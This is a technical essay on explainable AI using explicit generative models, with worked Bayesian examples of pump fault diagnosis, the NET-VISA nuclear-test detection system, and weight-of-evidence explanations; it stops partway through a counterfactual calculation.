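# Building explainable AI systems on explicit generative models

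## Explicit generative models and the networks they are compared with

An explicit generative model is a joint probability distribution over causes and data whose designers have stated what every variable and dependency means. For example, a diagnostic model has a variable for the disease, a variable for each finding, and a probability for each finding given the disease. A program can then work backwards from the findings to calculate the probability of the disease. Such models are old, but they now interest researchers as a route to explainable AI because deep neural networks, which often predict better, have inner workings that nobody can simply read.

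### From causes to data and back

Write x for the data and y for what one wants to know about them, such as a class label. A discriminative model learns p(y | x), the probability of the label given the data, and contains no account of how the data arose. Most image classifiers are of this type: pixels go in and class probabilities come out. A generative model specifies the joint distribution p(x, y), usually in two pieces. One is the prior p(y), the probability of each cause before anyone has looked at the data. The other is the likelihood p(x | y), the probability of the data if that cause were at work. Bayes' rule turns the two round:

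p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ p(x | y′) p(y′)

The sum is over every possible value y′ of the label. The result is the posterior, the probability of the cause given the data, and computing it is called inference.

Suppose that 2% of a hospital's patients have a certain lung disease, and that a shadow appears on the x-rays of 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. For a patient with a shadow, the numerator in Bayes' rule is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, the denominator is 0.016 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.114, and the posterior probability of disease is about 14%. A discriminative model trained on enough of the hospital's records would also arrive at 14%, but it would not contain the disease rate and the two shadow rates from which Bayes' rule calculates it.

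Suppose both models are now used in a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease. Once the prior is updated, the generative model gives a posterior of 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 67%, while the discriminative model still gives 14%. This is a simple example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it meets in use. A statistician who knows both disease rates can also correct the discriminative output by rescaling its odds, but the generative model has a labelled parameter for the correction. If the clinic differs in its x-ray equipment and not in its patients, the likelihood is wrong and the generative model errs too.

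Most models also contain latent variables, quantities that nobody observes and that the program must infer. Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, gives the example of a brain scan in an article for *ERCIM News*. Three groups of variables generate the image: the disease y, the hospital s where the scan took place, and a set z of properties such as the size and shape of the brain. If the three are independent beforehand and the hospital is known, the program gets the probability of the disease by averaging over all the brains the patient might have:

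p(y | x, s) ∝ p(y) Σ p(z) p(x | y, s, z), with the sum over z

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total over all diseases gives the posterior. Welling expects this kind of inverted classifier to do worse, in general, than a direct mapping from input to label when labelled data are plentiful. When data are scarce relative to the difficulty of the task, he thinks the benefit of the expert knowledge in the model may outweigh this disadvantage.

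### Two uses of the word "generative"

The brain-scan model is explicit in one respect if its designers decided that a component of z represents brain volume and tied it to measurements of volume. If a neural network instead learned z during training, the model is a deep generative model, meaning that nobody assigned meanings to its internal variables. The diagram looks the same in both cases.

The systems popularly called generative AI are deep generative models. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images step by step. Running it on pure noise produces a new image, and this procedure defines a probability distribution over images. Both models are therefore generative in the statistical sense, but neither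 contains a variable that its designers defined to represent a disease, a motive or a fact about the world.

The philosophical literature has a name for what is missing. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, takes from Freiesleben and colleagues the term "elementwise representationality": each component of the model stands for something. In a simple physics model the mass parameter is the mass of the object. The individual weights of a deep network do not map clearly on to anything outside it. Oh is writing about networks that predict and leaves generative ones aside, but language and diffusion models consist of the same sort of weights, and it is hard to see why the point would not carry over. Researchers do sometimes discover after training that part of a network tracks a recognisable concept. That is an empirical finding about the network, which further experiments may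 overturn, whereas the meaning of a variable in an explicit model is a stipulation. (A stipulation can of course be a bad description of the world.)

A language model can also generate an explanation of an answer it has just given. The explanation may be correct, but nothing in the way the model works guarantees that it describes the computation that produced the answer.

### What "explainable" can mean

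People call a system explainable for at least three properties. The model may be readable, so that a person can follow how it turns inputs into outputs. The system may come with an explanation of a particular output, such as why it refused a loan. Or its behaviour may be predictable, so that a user can tell in advance what it will do with a new case and where it will fail.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025) follow a survey by Guidotti and colleagues in distinguishing readability from the explanation of single outputs. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, defines explainable systems as ones that can explain their rationale to a user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). A system could meet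 that definition even if no one had read the model inside it.

In practice, a system can have one of these properties without another. *The Quest for Interpretable and Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of an extremely large decision tree, which an expert can in principle follow branch by branch but a lay person will find impenetrable. Somebody still has to choose what to include when explaining one of its outputs, and the same paper cites social scientists and philosophers for the view that a good explanation is contrastive (why this and not that), minimal, and fitted to what the asker already knows. A system can also become more predictable without becoming readable. DARPA slides of July 2021 by Matt Turek describe a tool from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare that explained a classifier of collapsed lungs by showing well-chosen examples. The radiologists who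 tried it could predict the algorithm's output better than they could predict the condition.

An explicit generative model is readable by design, at least while it is small. Its other two properties do not follow automatically.

### The dispute over post-hoc explanation

The usual remedy for a network that nobody can interpret is a post-hoc explanation, which a second procedure generates after the network has produced its output. SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the input features. A saliency map highlights the regions of an image that most influenced the output.

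The best-known attack on this practice is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019. Rudin begins by arguing that if an explanation matched the black box in every case, one could keep the explanation and discard the black box. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong in some cases, and the user does not know which. An explanation model that agrees with the original on 90% of cases misdescribes the other 10%.

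A faithful explanation, in the sense that matters here, describes the computation that produced the output, so agreement on outputs is too weak a standard. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the fitted model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate a score that doesn't use it. The fitted model may therefore predict the score well and still be a false description of how COMPAS computes it.

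An explanation can be accurate and still contain too little information to be useful. Rudin shows saliency maps of one picture of a dog for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", and the two maps look almost the same. They show the user which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them. Black boxes are also hard to combine with information from outside the database. COMPAS does not take into account the seriousness of the current offence, and a judge who wants to consider it cannot tell how much to adjust the score. Complicated inputs also make mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries, and if each independently had a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms would contain at least one.

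Rudin calls it a myth that models must lose accuracy to be readable. Such a loss, if large, would be a reason to accept bad explanations, but she reports that on structured data with meaningful features the differences between methods are often small. In her own work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and then repairing the data brought significant gains. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a possible explanation. A dataset may have a great many models of nearly equal accuracy, called the Rashomon set, and a modeller can look for a readable one among them. The claim is weaker for photographs and other raw data, where Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains and says only that some forms of interpretability can be built into such networks without losing accuracy. Her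 definition of an interpretable model is broad, and she lists generative structure among the constraints that can make a model interpretable, so explicit generative models fit it.

The dilemma counts against any compact substitute for the whole network but not against a limited statement that is true, so it proves less than its wording suggests. For example, if a bank's network refuses an applicant but would have accepted her with $1,000 less debt, anyone with access to the network can confirm this by running it again with the lower debt. Rudin's objection to such counterfactual explanations is instead that the smallest sufficient change varies from person to person and leaves out circumstances that the database does not record.

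The main reply is that post-hoc explanations can be useful even though they are approximations. Hatherley and colleagues point out that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, yet patients and colleagues rely on those reasons. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. Hatherley and colleagues then cite empirical evidence. In an experiment by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with an AI system and saliency masks than with the black box alone, and were more likely to overrule the system when it was wrong. Wang and Yin found that post-hoc explanations made users better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. Hatherley and colleagues also report contrary findings, including a study in which teams of people and AI performed worse with explanations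 than without them.

Oh makes a similar defence for science, arguing that biologists want to understand the phenomenon rather than the network, and that an approximate account of the network may suggest a hypothesis they can test in the laboratory. Oh also acknowledges opposing evidence, including proofs by Bassan and colleagues and by Adolfi and colleagues that producing explanations that are both faithful and interpretable is computationally intractable for most non-trivial models.

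These replies rebut the claim that post-hoc explanations are useless, but not the claim that they are unfaithful. How much unfaithfulness matters depends on what the user means to do next. In a footnote, Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who rejects a technical improvement, citing lack of budget, when he is really worried about his own position. Lack of budget may be a perfectly good justification, but a colleague who finds the money will still be refused. An unfaithful reason fails when someone acts on it to change the outcome.

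### Where the design came from

Explicit generative models in AI derive technically from the Bayesian network, which Judea Pearl set out in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a probability for each variable given the variables that point to it. Welling, who cites the book, highlights the advantage that experts can write what they know directly into the diagram and the rest can be learned from data. He adds that the arrows need not represent causes; representing causes requires an extension, the structural equation model. In 2013 Christopher Bishop of Microsoft Research described what he called model-based machine learning, in which the developer writes a model for the problem at hand and general-purpose software does the inference.

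DARPA officials present the idea as part of a third wave of AI. The first wave used handcrafted rules, and the second used statistical learning from large datasets. John Launchbury, then director of the agency's Information Innovation Office, described the three waves in a video covered by Opus Research's *DARPA's Latest Take on AI Illuminates the Course of Intelligent Assistance* (2017). In the third wave, according to Gunning's slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, engineers will build systems that themselves "construct explanatory models for classes of real world phenomena". This is more ambitious than an explicit generative model, which people may write by hand. In September 2018 the agency announced more than $2 billion for new and existing programmes under the name AI Next. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* page, which now marks the campaign as complete, describes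 systems that acquire knowledge through "generative contextual and explanatory models".

In March 2023 Turek, by then deputy director of the same office, said in an interview for DefenseScoop's *How DARPA's AI Forward program seeks 'new directions'* that he had not yet seen a successful example of third-wave AI. He placed ChatGPT and similar systems in the second wave. This is one official's judgement, but he had good reason to want third-wave AI to succeed.

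DARPA's programme on explainable AI, which ran from 2017 to 2021, was one of the efforts meant to lead to the third wave. Eleven teams built systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha describe three strategies: altering deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, learning models with a more interpretable or causal structure, and experimenting on a black box to infer an approximate model of it. One team, led by Charles River Analytics, used a generative probabilistic program for the third strategy. It switched concepts on and off in the input to a neural network and built a causal model of the effects. The causal model is readable, but it is still a post-hoc account of the network. Gunning and Aha also count probabilistic graphical models, which include Bayesian networks, among the recent techniques that are "opaque", which suggests that representing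 a model as a graph is not enough to explain it.

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) is the programme's retrospective on its goals, organisation and progress. The conclusions about users are in Turek's slides, which list about 12,700 participants, 10,800 of them in unsupervised studies. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and they were most valuable when the AI was wrong and in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting them could make people do worse. Letting users advise the system raised trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved. The slides cite an evaluation report of May 2019, from the programme's first phase, so some of these findings may rest on early prototypes. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), by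 participants in the programme, adds that users' mistaken ideas of how AI works were an unforeseen hurdle.

We can't infer from these conclusions whether a faithful explanation helps people more than an unfaithful one. The programme's chart of accuracy against explainability also doesn't establish how much accuracy, if any, we lose by using a readable model. DARPA labelled the chart "notional", and Rudin complained that its axes had no units and that there was no data behind its points.

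The case for using an explicit generative model instead of a deep network therefore rests on three claims, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that the explanations are faithful, because the variables in the explanation are the variables in the computation. This is true by construction as long as the program computes the posterior from the stated model, but it becomes doubtful once an unreadable network does part of the computation. The second is that the behaviour is predictable, so that someone who knows the model can say beforehand what the system will do. The third concerns the drawbacks, which may be lower accuracy, more labour or more computation. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take expert time and can pose hard computational problems, but argues that in high-stakes decisions a flawed model is worse. That is plausible for a court or a hospital, but much less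 obvious for a system that sorts holiday photographs.

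## Choosing the variables, the structure and the probabilities

An explanation can describe a model's computation faithfully and still mislead if the model describes the world poorly. How well the model describes the world depends largely on choices people make before the program sees any data. The usual order is to list the questions the system must answer, name the variables, draw the dependencies, choose the form of each conditional distribution, set the numbers, and then simulate from the model to see whether the output looks plausible. If it does not, the modeller returns to an earlier step.

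### Questions, variables and arrows

The operator of a hypothetical pump has a flow meter and a vibration sensor. The operator wants to know which of two faults, a blocked filter or a worn bearing, probably caused the readings, and whether cleaning the filter would restore the flow. These questions call for four true-or-false variables: B for a blocked filter, W for a worn bearing, L for low flow and V for strong vibration. If the operator also wanted to know how many weeks the bearing will last, W would need more than two values.

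Each variable needs a definition precise enough for two technicians to agree on its value after inspecting the same pump. "Low flow" might mean less than 40 litres a minute for an hour. If the engineer who estimates the probability of wear and the technician who records wear mean different things by "worn", any explanation that uses W will mix up the two meanings.

In the diagram, arrows run from B to L, from W to L and from W to V. The missing arrows are assumptions as well. There is none between B and W, so a blocked filter makes a worn bearing neither more nor less likely. There is none from B to V, so a blocked filter does not make the pump vibrate, and if real blocked filters do, the program will wrongly blame the bearing. The joint distribution is then a product with one factor for each variable:

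p(B, W, L, V) = p(B) p(W) p(L | B, W) p(V | W)

Four true-or-false variables have 16 combinations, so a table of the whole joint distribution needs 15 separate probabilities (the last follows because all 16 add up to one). The factors need only eight: one each for B and W, four for L and two for V.

The modeller has to decide whether the arrows are causal or predictive. A predictive arrow means that one variable helps to predict another, which is enough for diagnosis as long as conditions stay the same. Causal arrows are harder to justify, but answering the operator's question about cleaning the filter requires them because the question is about the effect of an action. The probabilities for causal arrows also tend to be easier for people to supply. An engineer can often say how a worn bearing behaves, but the proportion of vibrating pumps that have worn bearings changes with the maintenance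 schedule.

Experts can draw the arrows, or an algorithm can learn them from data. Asking experts works when there are few records, and they can justify each arrow and include a dangerous fault that has never occurred. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes that domain experts, legal authorities or auditors should fix the variables, causal structure and priors of a system for deciding benefit claims before it handles any case. A claimant could then contest a particular dependency, and later changes to the model would need authorisation. But experts do forget causes and disagree with each other, and this position paper, which uses an imagined scenario, has no evidence on how easily such a group would agree on a diagram.

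Structure learning takes one of two main approaches. Some algorithms test which variables are independent of each other, given the rest, and remove arrows accordingly. Others search for the diagram with the best score, where the score rewards fit and penalises complexity. In the Bayesian version the score of a structure m, given data D, is its posterior probability:

p(m | D) ∝ p(m) p(D | m)

The term p(D | m) is the average probability of the data over all the parameter values that m allows, weighted by their prior. A structure with many adjustable parameters spreads its probability over many possible datasets, so it scores lower than a simpler structure that fits the observed data equally well. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) weights rival scientific models this way, using a language model to propose the candidates. The pump has four variables, which allow 543 diagrams without loops,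 so we can score every one, but ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸, which is too many for an exhaustive search.

Leonelli suggests using structure learning alongside expert elicitation where data exist, but warns that learned structures may be harder to defend. A sensible compromise is for the experts to rule out what they know to be impossible, such as an arrow from a later event to an earlier one, and let the algorithm choose among the remaining diagrams.

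### A fixed graph or a program

A fixed graph suits the pump because every inspection involves the same four variables. The alternative is a probabilistic program, a program that makes random choices and can be conditioned on data. In a simple notation where `flip(p)` gives 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the whole pump model takes four lines:

```
B = flip(0.10)
W = flip(0.05)
L = flip(1 - 0.98 * 0.20**B * 0.70**W)
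V = flip(0.90 if W else 0.05)
```

Each run simulates one pump. The simplest way to condition on low flow is to run the program many times and keep only the runs in which L is 1.

Programs are useful when the number of things to be modelled is unknown. A program for a city's water mains could draw the number of broken pipes and then a position and size for each, which a graph with a fixed set of variables cannot do. But a reader can see the pump's dependencies at a glance in a diagram, and may have to trace loops and function calls to find them in a long program. General-purpose inference for programs can also be slow or unreliable. So a graph is the better choice when it can express the problem.

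### Noisy-OR

The third line of the program is a noisy-OR, a standard formula for an effect with several possible causes. Each cause that is present gets its own independent chance of producing the effect. A blocked filter lowers the flow with probability 0.80 and a worn bearing with probability 0.30. These are the strengths of the two causes. There is also a "leak" of 0.02, which has nothing to do with water: it stands for every cause that the modeller left out. The flow stays normal only if all the causes present, and the leak, fail to lower it, so

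P(L | B, W) = 1 − (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.80)^B × (1 − 0.30)^W

where B and W are 1 if the fault is present and 0 if it is absent.

| Blocked filter | Worn bearing | Calculation | P(L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1 − 0.98 | 0.02 |
| yes | no | 1 − 0.98 × 0.20 | 0.804 |
| no | yes | 1 − 0.98 × 0.70 | 0.314 |
| yes | yes | 1 − 0.98 × 0.20 × 0.70 | 0.863 |

A full table for n causes needs 2ⁿ numbers, while a noisy-OR needs n + 1. The saving is small for two causes, where the noisy-OR needs three numbers instead of four. With ten causes it needs 11 instead of 1,024, and with twenty it needs 21 instead of more than a million. The noisy-OR's numbers are also easier to elicit. Many engineers could estimate what each fault does alone, but no engineer can estimate how often the flow is low when faults two, five and nine occur together and the others don't.

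A noisy-OR needs so few numbers because it assumes that the causes act separately. It can't represent a fault that prevents low flow, or two faults that are harmless alone and serious together. Where engineers know of such an interaction, they should use a full table for the causes involved. The wording of the question used to estimate a cause's strength also matters, because the answer to "How often is the flow low when only the filter is blocked?" includes the leak. Here the leak raises the probability of low flow from 0.80 to 0.804, which is negligible, but a leak of 0.30 would raise it to 0.86.

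### Setting the numbers and simulating

The remaining numbers are the prior probabilities of a blocked filter (0.10) and a worn bearing (0.05), and the probability of vibration, which is 0.90 with a worn bearing and 0.05 without one. In practice, such numbers come from records, expert estimates or physical laws, often in combination.

Simulating from the prior is an easy way to see what the model's probabilities imply together. In 1,000 simulated inspections, about 112 pumps will have low flow, a little over 90 will vibrate and about 21 will do both. Slightly more than half of the vibrating pumps will have sound bearings. An engineer might find this absurd, because in her experience strong vibration nearly always means wear. She would then reconsider the 0.05 probability of vibration without wear, which looks small but applies to 95% of the pumps. This check requires only her own experience,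 so she can do it before anyone has collected data. Comparing the simulations with real records is a separate and stricter test.

### NET-VISA, a model for detecting nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would outlaw all nuclear explosions. Its preparatory organisation runs a worldwide network of sensors and a data centre in Vienna. Software at the data centre processes the signal from each seismic station and reports "arrivals", moments when the shaking rises sharply above its recent level. As many as 90% of these are false. A second program works out which arrivals came from the same earthquake or explosion, and where and when it happened. The existing program for this, Global Association, grouped arrivals by rules of thumb. It missed nearly a third of the events in the magnitude range of interest, about half of those it reported were spurious, and a team of analysts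 corrected its output by hand. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) replaced Global Association with an explicit generative model.

NET-VISA looks for the set of events that best explains the arrivals. Each event has a time, a location, a depth and a magnitude. Each arrival has a time, a direction, an amplitude, a provisional label for the type of wave, and a "slowness", which indicates how steeply the wave came up. Nobody knows beforehand how many events there were, so a fixed graph cannot represent the problem. In the thesis *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, Arora therefore classes NET-VISA as an open-universe probability model, one in which the number of objects is uncertain.

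An event can send 14 types of wave to each of about 120 stations, and each station may or may not detect each wave. If a station that should have detected the event didn't, that therefore counts as evidence against the event, which classical methods usually ignore. The model also includes arrivals that come from no event, and "coda" arrivals, which are later peaks in the tail of a wave that the detection software wrongly reports as new waves. Up to half of all arrivals are coda arrivals. Arora and colleagues modelled them separately because the program would otherwise have inferred false events to explain them.

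Some of the distributions come from seismology. The predicted arrival time is the event time plus a travel time from a standard table and a random error. Most earlier methods used a normal distribution for this error, but Arora and colleagues found that a Laplace distribution, which makes large errors more likely, fitted better. Magnitudes follow the Gutenberg–Richter law, by which events become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. The prior for location puts 99.9% of its weight near past events and spreads the other 0.1% evenly over the Earth, so that the model allows for explosions anywhere.

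The numbers came mostly from two and a half months of data with 8,313 events and over a million arrivals. Some stations had hardly any detections of some types of wave, so Arora and colleagues used a hierarchical model, in which each station's parameters come from a distribution shared by all stations. The more records a station has, the more its parameters depend on its own data rather than on the average across stations.

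A model of this size is hard to read even when all its parts have stated meanings. The probability of detection is a logistic regression with 15 inputs for each type of wave at each station, or roughly 25,000 weights in all. *Model Visualization for NET-VISA* (2013), a conference poster, describes a web-based tool, then under development, for "peeking into" the model.

Simulating from the published priors also produces too few events above magnitude 3. The rate of 4.6 events an hour gives about 770 a week, and the Gutenberg–Richter law with its minimum magnitude of 2 puts only about 77 of them above magnitude 3, whereas the analysts' list for one test week has 722. This is probably because the rate comes from events that analysts found, while the magnitude law describes all events, most of them too small to find. A modeller who simulated a week of earthquakes would have noticed the mistake,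 though it probably did little harm, since arrivals at several stations will usually outweigh the prior on magnitude.

### How NET-VISA performed

Arora and colleagues tested NET-VISA on a week of data not used to set its parameters, with the analysts' list of 832 events as the standard. NET-VISA found 88.5% of the events and Global Association found 69.7%, so NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events without producing more false ones. Their average location errors were nearly the same, at 97 and 99 kilometres.

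NET-VISA improved most on Global Association where the evidence was weakest. When stations surrounded an event, both systems found every one. When all the detecting stations lay in roughly one direction from the event, NET-VISA found 77% and Global Association 49%. One such event was in the sea north of New Zealand. Global Association used a detection from the wrong station and placed the event 8 degrees from the analysts' location, while NET-VISA placed it 2 degrees away. Earthquakes had been common near NET-VISA's location, so the prior density there was roughly 1,500 times as high as at Global Association's, a factor that an analyst can look up and dispute.

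The comparison slightly favoured NET-VISA, which could use arrivals from auxiliary stations to propose an event, while Global Association could not. The result is also hard to interpret because the analysts' list is incomplete. Of the 132 events in a denser American catalogue of the continental United States, the analysts had found 3% and NET-VISA 14%, so some of NET-VISA's apparent false alarms were real events. For earthquakes deeper than 400 kilometres, NET-VISA did no better than Global Association and possibly worse, though there were only 31 of these, too few to be sure. NET-VISA's prior treats all depths down to 700 kilometres as equally likely everywhere, although deep earthquakes occur in known areas.

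The data centre ran its own test for three months from June 2012, with different rules for matching events. Of 7,898 events in its final reviewed list, NET-VISA matched 6,814 and Global Association 5,921. NET-VISA therefore missed 45% fewer events, or about 55% fewer excluding the 340 that neither system could have matched. This gain is smaller than in the original test but still large. About half of the events that each system reported had no match in the reviewed list.

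NET-VISA also outperformed the old system when one of its assumptions didn't hold. It treats events as independent, but a large earthquake sets off aftershocks. In the 27.5 hours after the Tohoku earthquake of March 2011 began, NET-VISA matched 862 of 1,078 reviewed events, while the old system matched 747. Of the events NET-VISA reported, 98% were in the reviewed list. It needed a machine with 160 processor cores to keep up with the data. These results show that an explicit model can beat a carefully tuned set of rules, but neither test included a neural network.

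Moving NET-VISA into routine use has taken much longer than designing it. The project began in 2009. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) reports that by September 2025 the data centre was adding NET-VISA events to its standard event lists and the developers were working on "long term priors". They estimate these priors from five to ten years of data so that the system behaves consistently from year to year. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that Working Group B, in which member states deal with verification, has approved NET-VISA with these priors as the new starting point for the analysts in provisional operations, but it does not report that the change is complete. Analysts will still review the events.

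### When several models fit the same data

In NET-VISA, physics determines the direction of the arrows, since arrivals do not cause earthquakes. In many other fields the direction is disputed, and a model that fits the data well may not settle it.

Suppose someone redraws the pump model with the arrow between W and V reversed, so that vibration wears out bearings. Using Bayes' rule, they can calculate the new model's probabilities from the original ones. The probability of vibration is 0.0925, and the probability of a worn bearing is 0.486 with vibration and 0.0055 without it. The new model then gives every combination of the four variables the same probability as the original does, so the two models fit any set of inspection records equally well. But if the operator fits new bearings to all the pumps, the original model predicts that the share with strong vibration will fall to 5%, while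 the reversed model predicts that it will stay at 9.25%.

Passive data (data collected without interfering) can still determine the direction of some arrows. Blocked filters and worn bearings are independent across all pumps, but dependent among pumps with low flow, because a low-flow pump without one fault is more likely to have the other. If there are no hidden variables and the independence is not a numerical coincidence, this pattern shows that both arrows point into L. An algorithm with enough complete records could recover these two arrows, but should leave the one between W and V undirected.

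A structure or parameter is identifiable if enough data would determine it. Murphy observes that models with latent variables are typically not identifiable from passive observation. In the pump example, the filter is latent if the operator records flow and vibration but nobody ever opens a pump to look at it. The distribution of these readings then depends on the filter only through the product of the probability that it is blocked and the probability that a blocked filter lowers the flow, 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. A model in which 80% of filters are blocked, and each lowers the flow with probability 0.10, has the same product and fits equally well, even though its blocked filters are common and mostly harmless instead of rare and serious.

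An intervention can separate such models only if they predict different results. Fitting clean filters to every pump would not help, since both models predict that low flow would drop to about 3.5%. Blocking the filter on a test pump would separate them, because one predicts low flow in 81% of trials and the other in 13%. Opening some pumps and counting the blocked filters would also work. Murphy's system tries to automatically choose the experiment whose result should reveal most about which candidate model is right. It approximates how much an experiment would reveal by how much the candidates' predictions differ.

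Murphy's results include a case where a model predicted well but contained false dependencies. The task was to find the law for the speed of a simulated enzyme reaction. After 15 experiments, the system had found the true law multiplied by three extra factors. These involved a second ingredient, the reaction product and the acidity, none of which appears in the true law. The model still passed the benchmark, with an error of 0.033 against a limit of 0.05.

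Murphy scores models on how well they predict new experiments, not on whether they recover the true mechanism, because different latent models can make similar predictions even about interventions. This standard is reasonable for forecasting, but a chemist who read the fitted law as an explanation would wrongly conclude that acidity affects the reaction. The chemist would need an experiment that varied only the acidity to discover the mistake.

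## Computing an answer and explaining it

Once a modeller has chosen the variables, arrows and numbers, a program can calculate the answer to a question about the pump. Suppose the operator notices low flow and then strong vibration. Two possible faults give only four fault states, so the program can list them all and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each.

| Fault state | Prior | P(low flow) | P(vibration) | Posterior after low flow | Posterior after both readings |
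|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.855 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.153 | 0.040 |
| filter only | 0.095 | 0.804 | 0.05 | 0.682 | 0.180 |
| bearing only | 0.045 | 0.314 | 0.90 | 0.126 | 0.598 |
| both | 0.005 | 0.863 | 0.90 | 0.039 | 0.183 |

Given low flow, adding the two rows with a blocked filter gives P(B) = 0.721, and adding the two rows with a worn bearing gives P(W) = 0.165, so the filter is the more likely cause. When vibration is also observed, P(W) rises to 0.780 and P(B) falls to 0.362.

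The filter is now less likely to be blocked, even though nobody has inspected it and a blocked filter has no effect on vibration in this model. Its probability falls because vibration is evidence of a worn bearing, which can cause low flow on its own. This is explaining away, in which evidence for one cause lowers the probability of another. It does not necessarily rule out the other cause. If a mechanic confirmed that the bearing was worn, P(B) would drop to 0.234, which is still more than twice its prior, because a worn bearing lowers the flow only about 30% of the time. If the mechanic found the bearing sound, P(B) would rise to 0.817. Experiments are needed to find out how easily people follow this pattern.

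The most probable explanation is the single state with the highest posterior probability. Given only the low flow reading, it is a blocked filter with a sound bearing, which has probability 0.682. Given both readings, it is a worn bearing with a clear filter, which has probability 0.598.

### A ledger of evidence

A posterior of 0.362 doesn't show how much each reading contributed to it. For this we can use the weight of evidence, the logarithm of the factor by which an observation multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, the factor is a ratio of two likelihoods:

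weight of e for h = 10 log₁₀ [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

The 10 in front converts the result to decibans, a unit Alan Turing defined in his wartime codebreaking paper, *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015 edition). Adding ten decibans multiplies the odds by ten, and adding three roughly doubles them.

The prior odds of a blocked filter are 0.10 to 0.90, or −9.5 decibans. Low flow has a probability of 0.807 if the filter is blocked and 0.035 if it isn't, a ratio of about 23, which is worth 13.7 decibans. Vibration then counts against the filter by 6.6 decibans. The total is −2.5, which converts back to a probability of 0.362. (The rounded entries add up to −2.4.)

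The ledger looks different if the operator notices the vibration first:

| Entry for "the filter is blocked" | Low flow entered first | Vibration entered first |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| Low flow | +13.7 | +7.1 |
| Vibration | −6.6 | 0 |
| Total | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Vibration alone is no evidence about the filter, because the two are independent. It becomes relevant only once the flow is known to be low. Low flow is weaker evidence for a blocked filter when the operator already suspects the bearing. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) give the general formula in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*. The total weight is a sum in which each term is conditional on the evidence already entered, so changing the order usually changes the terms but not the total. Lacave and Díez (2002), in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, note the same dependence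 on order in the "evidence balance sheet", a graphical display that Madigan and colleagues designed in the 1990s.

The terms don't depend on order if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. In Turing's example, a man may have died of heart failure, and the evidence is that he died in bed, his father died of heart failure and his bedroom was on the ground floor. Turing treats these facts as independent given the cause of death, so he multiplies their factors to get 64, or 18 decibans. Flow and vibration are likewise independent once we know the state of the pump's bearing, so the entries for a worn bearing are −12.8 for the prior, +5.7 for low flow and +12.6 for vibration, whichever reading comes first.

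There are other ways to divide up the credit for the filter. Averaging over both orders, as SHAP does with input features, gives +10.4 for low flow and −3.3 for vibration. Removing each reading in turn and measuring how the answer changes gives +7.1 and −6.6, which sum to 0.5, although the readings together moved the odds by 7.1. So the vibration counts against the filter by 0, 3.3 or 6.6 decibans, depending on the convention, and all of these numbers are correctly calculated from the same transparent model. A system that prints such attributions should state its convention. It would probably do better to also explain that vibration suggests a worn bearing, which can lower the flow.

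Alvarez-Melis and colleagues recommend the weight of evidence partly because it keeps the prior separate from the evidence. People often neglect base rates, and a ledger that starts at −9.5 decibans at least shows them the base rate. For problems with many classes, they propose explaining in stages. A program might first show why the evidence favours viral diseases over bacterial ones, and then why it favours one virus over the others.

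### What a repair would have done

The operator may also ask whether the flow would have been normal if the bearing had not been worn. This is a counterfactual question, one about what would have happened in this case had one variable been different. The posterior isn't enough to answer it, because a worn bearing may not have affected the flow.

To answer it, we have to treat the noisy-OR as a description of a mechanism, in which each fault and the leak has a hidden trigger that fires independently with the probability already given. The calculation then has three steps:

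1. Use the readings to update the probabilities of the faults and the triggers.
2. Set the bearing to "sound" and leave everything else as it was, including the triggers.
3. Work out the flow again.

A sound bearing would have cured the low flow only if the bearing was worn, its trigger fired and no other trigger did. The joint probability of this and the vibration is

0.05 × 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.98 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.0122

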